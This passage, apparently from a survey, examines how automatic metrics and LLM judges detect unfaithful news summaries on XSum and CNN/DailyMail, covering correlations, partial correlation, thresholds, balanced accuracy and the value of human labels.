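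This version of DAE was trained on machine-made paraphrases, without human labels. Links counted as unsupported if they appeared only in a paraphrase model's least probable outputs. As a result, the metric tends to accept links that also occur in the source and reject new ones. It was better at spotting invented content and swapped subjects than at accepting synonyms, a serious weakness on XSum.

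### Questions and answers

FEQA, which Durmus and colleagues introduced, tests a summary by generating questions from it:

1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary, such as "a Cardiff footbridge", "1962" and "a lorry".
2. A fine-tuned BART writes a question for each, such as "What hit the footbridge?"
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the article.
4. The score is the average word overlap ($F_1$) between the article's answers and the phrases in the summary.

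*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduces a similar metric, QAGS. It answers each question once from the article and once from the summary, then compares the answers.

The article does not say what hit the footbridge or when it opened, so both questions should score zero. For the third, the article's answer might be "the Mill Lane footbridge". That shares one word with "a Cardiff footbridge" (the calculation usually ignores "a" and "the"), so a correct match gets only 0.4. The summary's score is 0.4/3, or 0.13, which is rightly low. But the faithful summary also loses points for a correct match, because "a river crossing" and "the bridge" share no words and would score zero.

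The generated question can also contain the error. If the question is "What did a lorry hit?", the model may well answer "the footbridge" and the metric will record a match. Maynez and colleagues found cases like this with their question-answering metric. In one, annotators had marked hallucinations in a summary about Leeds United beating Huddersfield Town in a cup match. The question repeated the summary's details except the opponent, which the model found in the article.

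Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions. About 94% were mostly well formed, but the question-answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. It often gave an answer when the article had none, or no answer when the article had one.

Question-answering metrics are also slow. In Li and colleagues' test, FEQA took three seconds per summary, compared with 0.06 for FactCC. Their own metric, ClozE, has a model fill in blanked-out phrases instead of writing questions, and takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

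### Early correlations with human judgment

Researchers usually test a metric by its correlation with human ratings of the same summaries. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient first replaces the scores with their ranks, so only their order matters. If people rate five summaries 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and a metric gives them 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.99, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.73.

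In 2020, Maynez and colleagues compared several metrics with their annotators' judgments of faithfulness on XSum. The Spearman correlation was 0.43 for entailment and 0.04 for question answering, which both compare the summary with the article, and 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore, which compare it with the reference summary. For judgments of whether a summary was true in the world, entailment's correlation fell to 0.26, as one would expect of a metric that compares the summary only with the article.

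Durmus and colleagues' results from the same year look very different. The table gives Pearson's coefficient for 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail systems and 286 from XSum systems.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 with the reference | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-1 with the article | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore with the article | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Entailment | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| FEQA | 0.32 | 0.26 |

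Overlap with the article correlated weakly with human ratings on CNN/DailyMail (0.12 to 0.16 across the ROUGE variants and both coefficients) and not at all on XSum. FEQA was the only metric with a statistically significant correlation on XSum. BERTScore's coefficient was nearly the same on both datasets, but it was not significant on XSum because there were fewer sentences. FEQA clearly did best, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the human ratings.

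Wang and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for QAGS on CNN/DailyMail, 0.55, but only 0.17 on XSum. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.29 to 0.13 and BERTScore from 0.28 to 0.03. For XSum, they put the reference summary back at the start of the article for both the annotators and QAGS, because errors had been hard to judge without the facts it contained. The annotators still agreed less on XSum (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, against 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail), and inconsistent human labels lower any metric's correlation with them.

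### Why pooling inflates agreement

A metric can correlate well with human ratings even if it cannot tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one produced by the same system.

| Dataset | Human score | Metric score | Human score minus dataset average | Metric score minus dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
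| CNN/DailyMail | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| XSum | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| XSum | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| XSum | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| XSum | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Over all eight summaries, the Pearson correlation between the metric's scores and people's ratings is 0.90. Within each dataset, however, the metric is useless because it gives better and worse summaries the same scores. The overall correlation is high only because people and the metric both score the CNN/DailyMail summaries higher, and a program that counted copied words could also score them higher.

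A *partial correlation* removes this effect. It subtracts each group's average from the scores and correlates what is left (the last two columns), which gives 0 here. Pagnoni and colleagues used partial correlations for their FRANK benchmark in 2021, treating every combination of system and dataset as a group. Grouping by system matters too, because error rates varied widely between systems on the same dataset.

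| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, Pearson | CNN/DailyMail, Spearman | XSum, Pearson | XSum, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 with the reference | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore precision with the article | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| DAE | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| FEQA | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| QAGS | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| OpenIE | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.45 |

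(OpenIE extracts statements of the form subject, relation, object from both texts and matches them.)

FEQA, the best metric in Durmus and colleagues' study, has a correlation close to zero on both datasets. Li and colleagues used the FRANK labels to calculate ordinary Pearson correlations, which don't control for differences between systems, and got 0.53 for FEQA on CNN/DailyMail and 0.15 on XSum. Much of FEQA's apparent success on CNN/DailyMail therefore seems to come from differences between systems. However, the two teams ran FEQA separately, so differences in set-up may also explain part of the gap.

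On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.55 in Wang and colleagues' tests to 0.13 in FRANK. One likely reason is that FRANK used ten questions per summary instead of 20. When Wang and colleagues reduced the number to ten, the correlation dropped to 0.41. Pooling does not explain the fall from 0.55 to 0.13, because they had tested a single system on each dataset.

DAE was also at a disadvantage in FRANK because its input was limited to 128 tokens for the article and summary together, which excluded most of a typical article.

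The metrics also agree poorly with each other. FactCC and DAE both test entailment, but their partial correlation with each other was only 0.10, and they catch different errors. Pagnoni and colleagues left out one broad class of error at a time and found that FactCC was best at finding wrong actions, participants and circumstances, and DAE at finding errors that span several sentences, such as a pronoun without an antecedent. BERTScore's correlation with human judgments came mainly from out-of-article information and garbled sentences.

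Partial correlation can be too strict for comparing the faithfulness of two systems, because it discards the differences between systems that a metric needs to detect. But existing metrics may add little for this purpose. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that word overlap ranked systems by faithfulness as well as the newer learned metrics did. Overlap fails when all the systems reword heavily, and the learned metrics also had trouble ranking systems that were both abstractive and faithful.

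### Do metrics do worse on XSum?

FRANK suggests that most metrics agree less well with human judgments on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail when agreement is measured by Pearson's coefficient. FactCC's correlation falls from 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.07 on XSum, and DAE's falls from 0.25 to 0.04. (The paper's text describes a fourfold drop for the entailment metrics, but the correlations in its table fall by a factor of five or six.) By Spearman's coefficient, FactCC's correlation falls only from 0.33 to 0.25, and DAE's rises from 0.24 to 0.28.

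Badly spaced scores in roughly the right order cannot explain FactCC's results on XSum. FactCC gives each sentence a 0 or a 1, and the human labels for one-sentence summaries are apparently also 0 or 1. When both scores have only two values, converting them to ranks does not change the correlation, so the two coefficients must be equal.

The difference probably comes from subtracting the group averages before ranking. Suppose two systems each produce 100 summaries, of which 10 are faithful for the first system and 30 for the second. The metric passes 10 and 30 summaries at random, so one of those it passes is faithful for the first system and nine are for the second. Subtracting the averages turns the first system's zeros into −0.1 and the second's into −0.3, in both the human and the metric scores. Pearson's coefficient is then 0, as it should be for a metric that passes summaries at random.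 But Spearman's coefficient is 0.18, because ranking puts every −0.3 below every −0.1 even though both were originally zeros.

This would also explain how OpenIE can have a Pearson correlation of 0.00 and a Spearman correlation of −0.45 on the same summaries. DAE's correlation of 0.28 is also hard to interpret because the human scores take only two values, even though DAE's own scores do not. Pearson's coefficient is safer to rely on for XSum.

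However, Pearson's coefficient exaggerates the difference between CNN/DailyMail and XSum, because faithful summaries are so rare in FRANK's XSum half. Suppose a metric passes every faithful summary and a quarter of the unfaithful ones. Its correlation with the human labels is 0.79 if 43% of summaries are unfaithful, as on CNN/DailyMail, but 0.44 if 92% are, as on XSum, even though its accuracy on each kind of summary is the same in both cases.

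Wang and colleagues' labels provide another test, without pooling systems. Li and colleagues ran 11 existing metrics on them, and all 11 had a lower Pearson correlation with the labels on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. BERTScore fell from 0.57 to 0.02, FactCC from 0.58 to 0.34, and FEQA from 0.56 to 0.32. This comparison isn't clean either, because the two datasets' summaries came from different systems and the XSum labels were less consistent. Still, the drop is too widespread to be an accident of one metric or one benchmark. It is also to be expected, since nearly all the metrics depend in some way on the summary and the article using similar words.

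### Why entailment succeeded in one study and failed in another

On XSum, entailment scores correlated better with human ratings than any other metric in Maynez and colleagues' study, at 0.43, but showed no relationship with them in Durmus and colleagues' study, at −0.04 on the same coefficient. With 286 sentences, chance can move a correlation by about 0.12, which is too little to explain the difference.

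Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, whereas Durmus and colleagues used a ready-made ESIM, an older recurrent network. Goyal and Durrett found that the choice of pretrained model can matter a great deal. They gave each model 373 sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles, each with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence, and counted how often the correct one scored higher. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT succeeded 72% of the time, RoBERTa 78% and ELECTRA 82%. DAE and human readers both reached 84%.

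But ESIM is not necessarily worse than BERT. In an earlier study by Falke and colleagues on the same 373 cases, ESIM ranked 68% correctly and BERT 64%, so the two teams' results for BERT differ by eight points. Goyal and Durrett also found that an entailment model's score on this test rose and fell during fine-tuning while its accuracy on MultiNLI rose steadily. A result from a single trained model may therefore be due to chance.

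How neutral cases are treated may also matter, because the article typically neither supports nor contradicts the information an XSum summary adds. Maynez and colleagues kept the neutral label, but Kryściński and colleagues removed neutral pairs when they trained BERT on MultiNLI for comparison with FactCC, and that model did little better than guessing.

The two teams also judged different sentences. Durmus and colleagues first removed sentences that readers found meaningless, while Maynez and colleagues kept incoherent summaries, which may be easy for an entailment model to reject. Neither study varied one factor at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

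Later results confirm that a metric's family is a poor guide to how well it works. When Li and colleagues ran other metrics on the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, the three entailment metrics had Pearson correlations of only 0.05 to 0.16. The question-answering metrics did better, reversing the order found in 2020, with 0.29 for FEQA and 0.46 for QuestEval. Tang and colleagues explain that QuestEval also generates questions from the article and answers them from the summary.

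### Newer metrics and language models as judges

*QAFactEval* (2021) improved question-based metrics by testing their components separately and replacing the weak ones. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it had the highest ordinary Pearson correlations on the FRANK labels, at 0.68 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.38 on XSum. These figures pool several systems, so they can't be compared with the partial correlations in FRANK.

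More recent metrics often prompt a language model to judge the summary. ChatGPT-DA, one of the simplest, has the model rate consistency from 0 to 100. Ramprasad (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared it with a range of specialised metrics and found it the most robust. A simple classifier separated easy examples, which could be judged from surface features, from hard ones, and every metric did substantially worse on the hard ones. Some metrics' scores changed more after harmless edits than after an error was corrected, and adding sentences with no content raised most metrics' scores.

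Studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about how far to trust language models as judges of summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) used human labels for English summaries in six domains to test metrics based on questions, entailment and GPT-4o. FineSurE, which used GPT-4o, agreed most closely with the human labels in four domains, including reports and meetings.

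*Real-World Summarization* (2025), which studied short hotel descriptions, reached the opposite conclusion. Entailment and simple statistical metrics correlated moderately with human judgments, while language models were unreliable judges of faithfulness. But the researchers tested the language models against crowd workers' annotations that they describe as less than satisfactory, so some of the disagreement may be due to the annotators' mistakes.

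The choice of judge model matters too. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), Zhang and colleagues had an annotator label 492 summary sentences without seeing the models' labels. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B's on up to 29%. Even the lower rate is a problem when few summary sentences are unsupported. In the 2026 audit of browser summaries, about 17% were unsupported, so a judge that is wrong about one sentence in ten could make a system look much better or worse than it is.

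## Detectors that must decide whether a summary is faithful

Correlations describe how a metric performs over many summaries, but filtering out unfaithful summaries requires a decision about each one. A detector makes that decision by passing a summary if its metric score is above a threshold and flagging it otherwise.

### Thresholds and balanced accuracy

A higher threshold catches more unfaithful summaries but also flags more faithful ones. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor basis for choosing the threshold when one kind of summary is much more common than the other. If 77 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, about the share that Maynez and colleagues found for early XSum models, a detector that flags every summary is 77% accurate.

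| Detector | Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries passed | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 77 of 77 | 0 of 23 | 77% | 50% |
| Flags 71 summaries | 60 of 77 | 12 of 23 | 72% | 65% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful ones passed. For the detector in the lower row, it is

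$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{60}{77} + \frac{12}{23}\right) = 0.65.$$

A detector that flags every summary as unfaithful has higher plain accuracy than one that passes them all, but it doesn't distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for passing every summary or guessing.

Balanced accuracy does not measure what share of the flagged summaries are unfaithful, because that also depends on how common errors are. In the example, 60 of the 71 flagged summaries are unfaithful. If only 10 of the 100 summaries were unfaithful, a detector with the same two rates would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 43 faithful ones.

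### One threshold for two datasets

Tang and colleagues combined their nine collections of human labels into a benchmark called AggreFact. They kept CNN/DailyMail and XSum separate and grouped the summaries by the kind of model that produced them: older models such as the Pointer-Generator, early Transformers such as BertSum, and the strongest fine-tuned models of the time (BART, PEGASUS and T5). They chose each metric's thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another.

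On average, every metric needed a lower threshold on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, whichever group of models wrote the summaries. Tang and colleagues attribute this to XSum's more abstractive summaries, which get low scores even when they are faithful. Models copy a lot on CNN/DailyMail, so even a small departure from the article may be a sign of an error.

Suppose a metric gives 0.4 to the faithful sentence about pedestrians losing a river crossing and 0.7 to the false but fully copied "Councillor Ann Reed found cracks in two supports". Any threshold low enough to pass the faithful sentence also passes the false one, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects the faithful sentence and passes the false one.

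As with correlations, mixing the datasets can hide this problem. Suppose a test set contains 100 summaries from each dataset, with the error rates that Pagnoni and colleagues found, 43% on CNN/DailyMail and 92% on XSum. It would have 135 unfaithful summaries and 65 faithful ones. A program that passed every CNN/DailyMail summary and flagged every XSum one, without reading any of them, would catch 92 of the unfaithful summaries and pass 57 of the faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 78% on the mixture but 50% on each dataset separately.

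In 2023, Tang and colleagues tested nine detectors on summaries by the strongest fine-tuned models, using a single threshold for each detector. Two of the detectors were versions of SummaC, which compares every summary sentence with every article sentence using an entailment model. SummaC-ZS keeps only the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, while SummaC-Conv learns to combine all of them. Four other detectors used ChatGPT with different prompts. Two of these four were prompted for a yes or no answer, so they needed no threshold.

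| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| QAFactEval | 67.8 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| SummaC-Conv | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 56.3 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning before yes or no | 52.5 | 55.9 |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | 56.3 | 57.8 |

(The figures are balanced accuracy in per cent. The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points on CNN/DailyMail and up to 3 points on XSum.)

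No detector did much better than 70% on either dataset. QuestEval and SummaC-ZS did clearly worse on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, while SummaC-Conv did slightly better. DAE, which its developers had trained on human labels for XSum summaries, had the best XSum result. An XSum summary often combines information from several parts of the article, so there may be no single article sentence that entails it. That may be why SummaC-ZS, which relies on the best single match, was not much better than guessing on XSum.

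The choice of thresholds can also change the ranking. When Tang and colleagues set separate thresholds for each collection and group of models, SummaC-Conv's result on CNN/DailyMail rose from 61.0 to 70.3, but QuestEval's fell from 70.2 to 63.7. QuestEval's fall is surprising because more closely fitted thresholds should help.

This is partly because some of the collections are tiny. One contributes only 34 of the 559 test summaries, and all 34 apparently have the same label, since every detector's reported score is a multiple of 1/34. QuestEval judged six of them correctly, which alone lowers its average by about three points.

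AggreFact also shows how much older benchmarks overstated detectors' accuracy. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% on summaries by the older models but 61.6% on those by the strongest ones, and all the other detectors also did worse on the newer summaries. Older models made more obvious errors, such as repetition, and they wrote 70% of AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail test summaries. An overall score would therefore mainly reflect how well a detector finds mistakes that better summarisers no longer make. There was no such general decline on XSum, where QAFactEval did better on the newer summaries (65.9% against 60.5%).

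### Recall by type of error

*Recall* is the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector catches. Tang and colleagues calculated it separately for different types of error, using summaries that contained only one type. About 90% of these summaries came from the older models and early Transformers.

The table covers errors in noun phrases, such as the lorry in the footbridge example, which is extrinsic.

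| Detector | Extrinsic, CNN/DailyMail | Extrinsic, XSum | Intrinsic, CNN/DailyMail | Intrinsic, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 72.3% | 40.6% | 62.8% | 33.2% |
| SummaC-ZS | 81.8% | 48.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% |
| SummaC-Conv | 76.4% | 64.5% | 62.8% | 54.1% |
| QAFactEval | 79.1% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 63.2% | 74.2% | 56.3% | 83.2% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning before yes or no | 61.8% | 77.2% | 54.1% | 83.2% |
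| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.8% | 53.7% | 65.0% | 55.6% |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | 68.2% | 64.7% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

The four detectors that don't use ChatGPT all caught a smaller share of the extrinsic errors on XSum, where such errors are most common. QAFactEval's recall fell from 79.1% to 55.1%. Faithful summaries on XSum contain many words that the article does not, so a new word, such as an invented name, is a much weaker sign of an error.

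Tang and colleagues report ChatGPT's results inconsistently. They write in the text that its recall was 20 to 30 points higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. In their table, however, the two yes-or-no prompts had higher recall on XSum, by 11 to 41 points depending on the type of error. Only the prompt for a score from 0 to 100 consistently had lower recall on XSum.

ChatGPT caught about 84% of the unfaithful XSum summaries, across all error types, when the prompt asked it to reason first. This high recall does not make it a good detector, because a program that flags every summary has a recall of 100%. On summaries by the older XSum models, ChatGPT's balanced accuracy with the same prompt was 50.1%. If its recall was about 84% there too, it passed only about 16% of the faithful summaries.

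Low recall is not conclusive either, because a lower threshold reduces recall by letting more summaries through. But QAFactEval's drop on XSum does seem to reflect a real loss of ability, because its balanced accuracy on summaries by the older models also fell, from 80.3% on CNN/DailyMail to 60.5% on XSum.

### What FaithBench's low scores mean

AggreFact contains no summaries by prompted language models, but *FaithBench*, which Bao and colleagues first released in 2024, consists of them. The best detector they tested, GPT-4-Turbo with a simple prompt, had a balanced accuracy of only 58%. GPT-4o reached 56%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than guessing, at 45%.

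To find hard cases, Bao and colleagues started with passages that all ten of their models had summarised. Some of these passages had been written to trick a model into making mistakes. The researchers ran five detectors on the summaries: two versions of GPT as judges and three specialised models. They counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging.

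This selection almost guarantees low scores for the five detectors. If they split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%, even if all five are right 95% of the time on ordinary summaries. GPT-4-Turbo was not one of the five, but it may well make similar mistakes.

Later tests suggest that the passages are also hard for other detectors. In 2025, Tamber and colleagues ran a range of detectors on four benchmarks. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters that had no part in the selection, had the following balanced accuracy:

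| Summaries | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| AggreFact, strongest fine-tuned models | 79.9% |
| RAGTruth, prompted language models | 79.4% |
| TofuEval, prompted language models, on meetings | 78.8% |
| *FaithBench*, prompted language models | 55.7% |

Prompted language models wrote the summaries in three of the four benchmarks, but the score was low only on *FaithBench*. The main cause is therefore more likely to be *FaithBench*'s choice of hard passages than a general inability to judge summaries written by language models.

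Detectors' scores also depend on how disputed labels are treated. Bao and colleagues used the worst label that any annotator gave a summary, counting "questionable" cases as unfaithful and "benign" ones as faithful. Tamber and colleagues used the majority's label and left out questionable and benign cases. With largely the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.3% under the first method and 62.5% under the second. The best result in Tamber and colleagues' comparison of existing methods was 68.8%, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting.

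Checking each claim in a summary separately, rather than the whole summary at once, raised the score of the small detector HHEM-2.1-Open on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7% but lowered it on AggreFact from 76.6% to 73.2%. This may be because a summary with several claims has more chances to fail, which makes the detector stricter. Being stricter would raise the score where the detector had been passing too many summaries and lower it elsewhere.

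### Language models as judges on XSum

Many recent studies use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-labelled datasets that includes AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries as separate parts. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists results for three language models from 2024. *GauntletScore* (2026) adds a fact-checking system from November 2026 that matches the best published results on the whole collection.

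| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.2 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.6 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 76.8 |
| GauntletScore | 76.45 | 74.95 |

(Balanced accuracy in per cent.)

All three language models did better on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and they scored higher on XSum than any detector did in Tang and colleagues' single-threshold test. GauntletScore improved on GPT-4o by about eight points on CNN/DailyMail but did not beat it on XSum. In a second comparison in the same paper, GauntletScore was 9 to 11 points better than two single "readers" on the same CNN/DailyMail claims, but at most 1.4 points better on XSum.

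Tamber and colleagues report a higher figure for GPT-4o on AggreFact, 80% to 82%, when it judged whole summaries. But they give one score for the newest summaries, without separating the datasets. This mixing and the prompts they used may each explain some of the difference.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on both datasets. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful examples, so its results are not comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

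| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 |
| o3-mini | 64.4 | 81.5 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 84.9 | 79.0 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 26 points on CNN/DailyMail and fell slightly on XSum. This is weak evidence that newer models have not become better at judging XSum summaries, because the test has only 91 XSum examples and chance alone could move a score by about nine points. The CNN/DailyMail set is also small, with 83 examples, only 21 of them unfaithful.

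The labels also favour some of the models. They come from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which corrected a sample from LLM-AggreFact and three other benchmarks. Four language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, first looked for labels they disagreed with. If the reasoning behind a disagreement passed an automatic check, people examined the example and could correct its label or remove it as ambiguous. As a result, some of the cases in which these models had contradicted the original label no longer count against them. For this reason, Seo and colleagues left all four out of their comparison of rankings before and after the corrections, but Si and colleagues' table includes three of them. The highest XSum score, o3-mini's 81.5, may therefore be inflated.

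The corrections changed the ranking of detectors. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of 1,749 examples were mislabelled or ambiguous. Once they had dealt with these, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind larger models that it had seemed to beat. The number of examples labelled unfaithful fell from 47 to 21 in the CNN/DailyMail part, but only from 50 to 49 in the XSum part. Labelling errors may therefore explain some of the low CNN/DailyMail scores on the original labels.

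### Results without XSum

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), one of the largest recent tests of language models as judges, used 2,700 examples from nine parts of LLM-AggreFact, including CNN/DailyMail. It excluded XSum because the prompt told the models not to rely on outside knowledge, and judging XSum summaries takes more inference than that instruction allows.

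With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 81.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.3%. These were leading models in early 2026, but GPT-4o, from 2024, also reached 81.3%. Either the newer models are hardly better at this task, or label errors keep all of them from scoring much higher. Seo and colleagues' findings make the second explanation plausible.

Ding and colleagues found a similar level in 2025 with new labels for *FaithBench*'s documents. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, far above the 58% that Bao and colleagues had reported for their best detector. The better judge may not explain the whole gap, because Ding and colleagues also judged single sentences instead of whole summaries, added summaries by newer models, and excluded sentences that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge. GPT-5 had also helped find possible errors in their labels, which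 may have raised its score.

Even so, GPT-5 caught only 71% of the unfaithful sentences, while passing about 94% of the faithful ones. DeepSeek-V3 was much more lenient, catching 21% and passing over 99%, for a balanced accuracy of 60.4%. In Tang and colleagues' test on summaries by early Transformers trained on XSum, ChatGPT with the reasoning prompt had almost the same balanced accuracy (60.9%), but its high recall suggests that it flagged most summaries. A user would need to know both rates to choose between two such detectors.

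### The prompt as a threshold

A judge that answers yes or no has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its prompt can have much the same effect. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for GPT-5-mini with several prompts. In one set of tests, switching from one prompt to another reduced false positives from 68 to 11 but increased misses from 10 to 21.

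Hsiao added two instructions to the prompt, a warning against overconfidence and a request to argue for both answers before choosing one. Together they lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for older models and raised it by 0.7 for newer ones. A prompt that worked well for one generation of models may therefore need retesting on the next.

A judge can also choose from more than two labels, which lets users decide how cautious to be. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 separate sentences that the article supports explicitly from those it supports only by implication. When they accepted only sentences that GPT-5 labeled as explicitly supported, more than 60% of all sentences passed, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. A person would still have to check the remaining sentences, nearly 40%. For this test, GPT-5 could search web pages that the annotators had collected, which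 an ordinary user would not have.

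## Human labels: what they add and how reliable they are

Every accuracy figure for a detector depends on human labels, and some detectors were also trained on them. Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to generate training examples automatically. Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested this approach on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and their experiment is the main evidence that finding errors on XSum requires human annotation.

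### Artificial errors as training data

They compared two ways of making errors. The first follows FactCC, in which a program swaps names, numbers and pronouns or adds "not". For example, it can replace "Norfolk" with "Ohio" in a summary about a gold pendant from a Norfolk field. Because the program makes the changes, it can record where each error is.

The second method uses a paraphrase model, which rewrites a reference summary in several ways and ranks the versions by probability. Goyal and Durrett took the tenth-ranked version, assuming it was more likely than the top-ranked one to contain a mistake, and labelled the new information in it as unsupported. For each dataset, they made about 50,000 examples with the first method and 40,000 with the second.

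They then trained three detectors, all based on ELECTRA, a pretrained Transformer with 110 million parameters:

- A whole-summary classifier reads the article and the summary and gives a single verdict.
- DAE (dependency arc entailment) judges each grammatical link in the summary from ELECTRA's vectors for the two linked words, and rejects the summary if any link lacks support.
- DAE-Weak also judges links, but learns from labels for whole summaries.

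Human annotators mark words, so the researchers labelled a link between two words as unsupported if either word was marked.

DAE-Weak has less to go on. If the label says only that the summary "A Cardiff footbridge has closed after a lorry hit it" is unfaithful, the model has to work out which links are to blame. Let $K$ be the links that also occur in the article, $N$ the new ones, and $p_a$ the model's probability that the article supports link $a$. For an unfaithful summary, training maximises

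$$\log \prod_{a \in K} p_a + \log\Bigl(1 - \prod_{a \in N} p_a\Bigr).$$

The first term trains the model to accept links it can find in the article. The second requires at least one new link to be wrong, without specifying which. With five new links at 0.9 each, the expression in the large brackets is 0.41. Lowering one of them to 0.1 raises the expression to 0.93, so the model can satisfy the label by treating only one link as wrong. For a faithful summary, the model learns to accept every link.

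### What 2,000 human labels added

The CNN/DailyMail test used 503 human-labelled summaries from ten systems. For XSum, Goyal and Durrett used the 2,500 summaries, including references, that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. They trained on 2,000 of these and tested on the other 500. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Tested on | Whole-summary classifier | DAE | DAE-Weak |
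|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and negations | CNN/DailyMail | 72.3 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | CNN/DailyMail | 64.4 | 72.1 | 71.1 |
| Swaps and negations | XSum | 50.9 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | XSum | 54.2 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| 2,000 human-labelled summaries | XSum | 65.6 | 78.7 | 70.9 |

On real XSum summaries, the detectors trained on artificial errors did little or no better than guessing, even though they correctly judged 94% to 98% of new artificial XSum examples. On CNN/DailyMail, accuracy on artificial examples was also above 90%, and it rose steadily during training while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated. High accuracy on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on real ones.

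The 2,000 human-labelled examples worked much better than 20 times as many artificial ones. Better labels explain only part of the gap between 65.6% and 78.7%, because the whole-summary classifier and DAE also work differently. The DAE-Weak results show that judging links instead of whole summaries added about five points, and using the annotators' word-level marks added another eight.

The span labels also improved DAE's ability to locate errors. Of the links it rejected, 70% were really unsupported, compared with 55% for DAE-Weak, and both found just under 80% of the unsupported links. (This is the detector that Goyal and Durrett later used to mask training words.)

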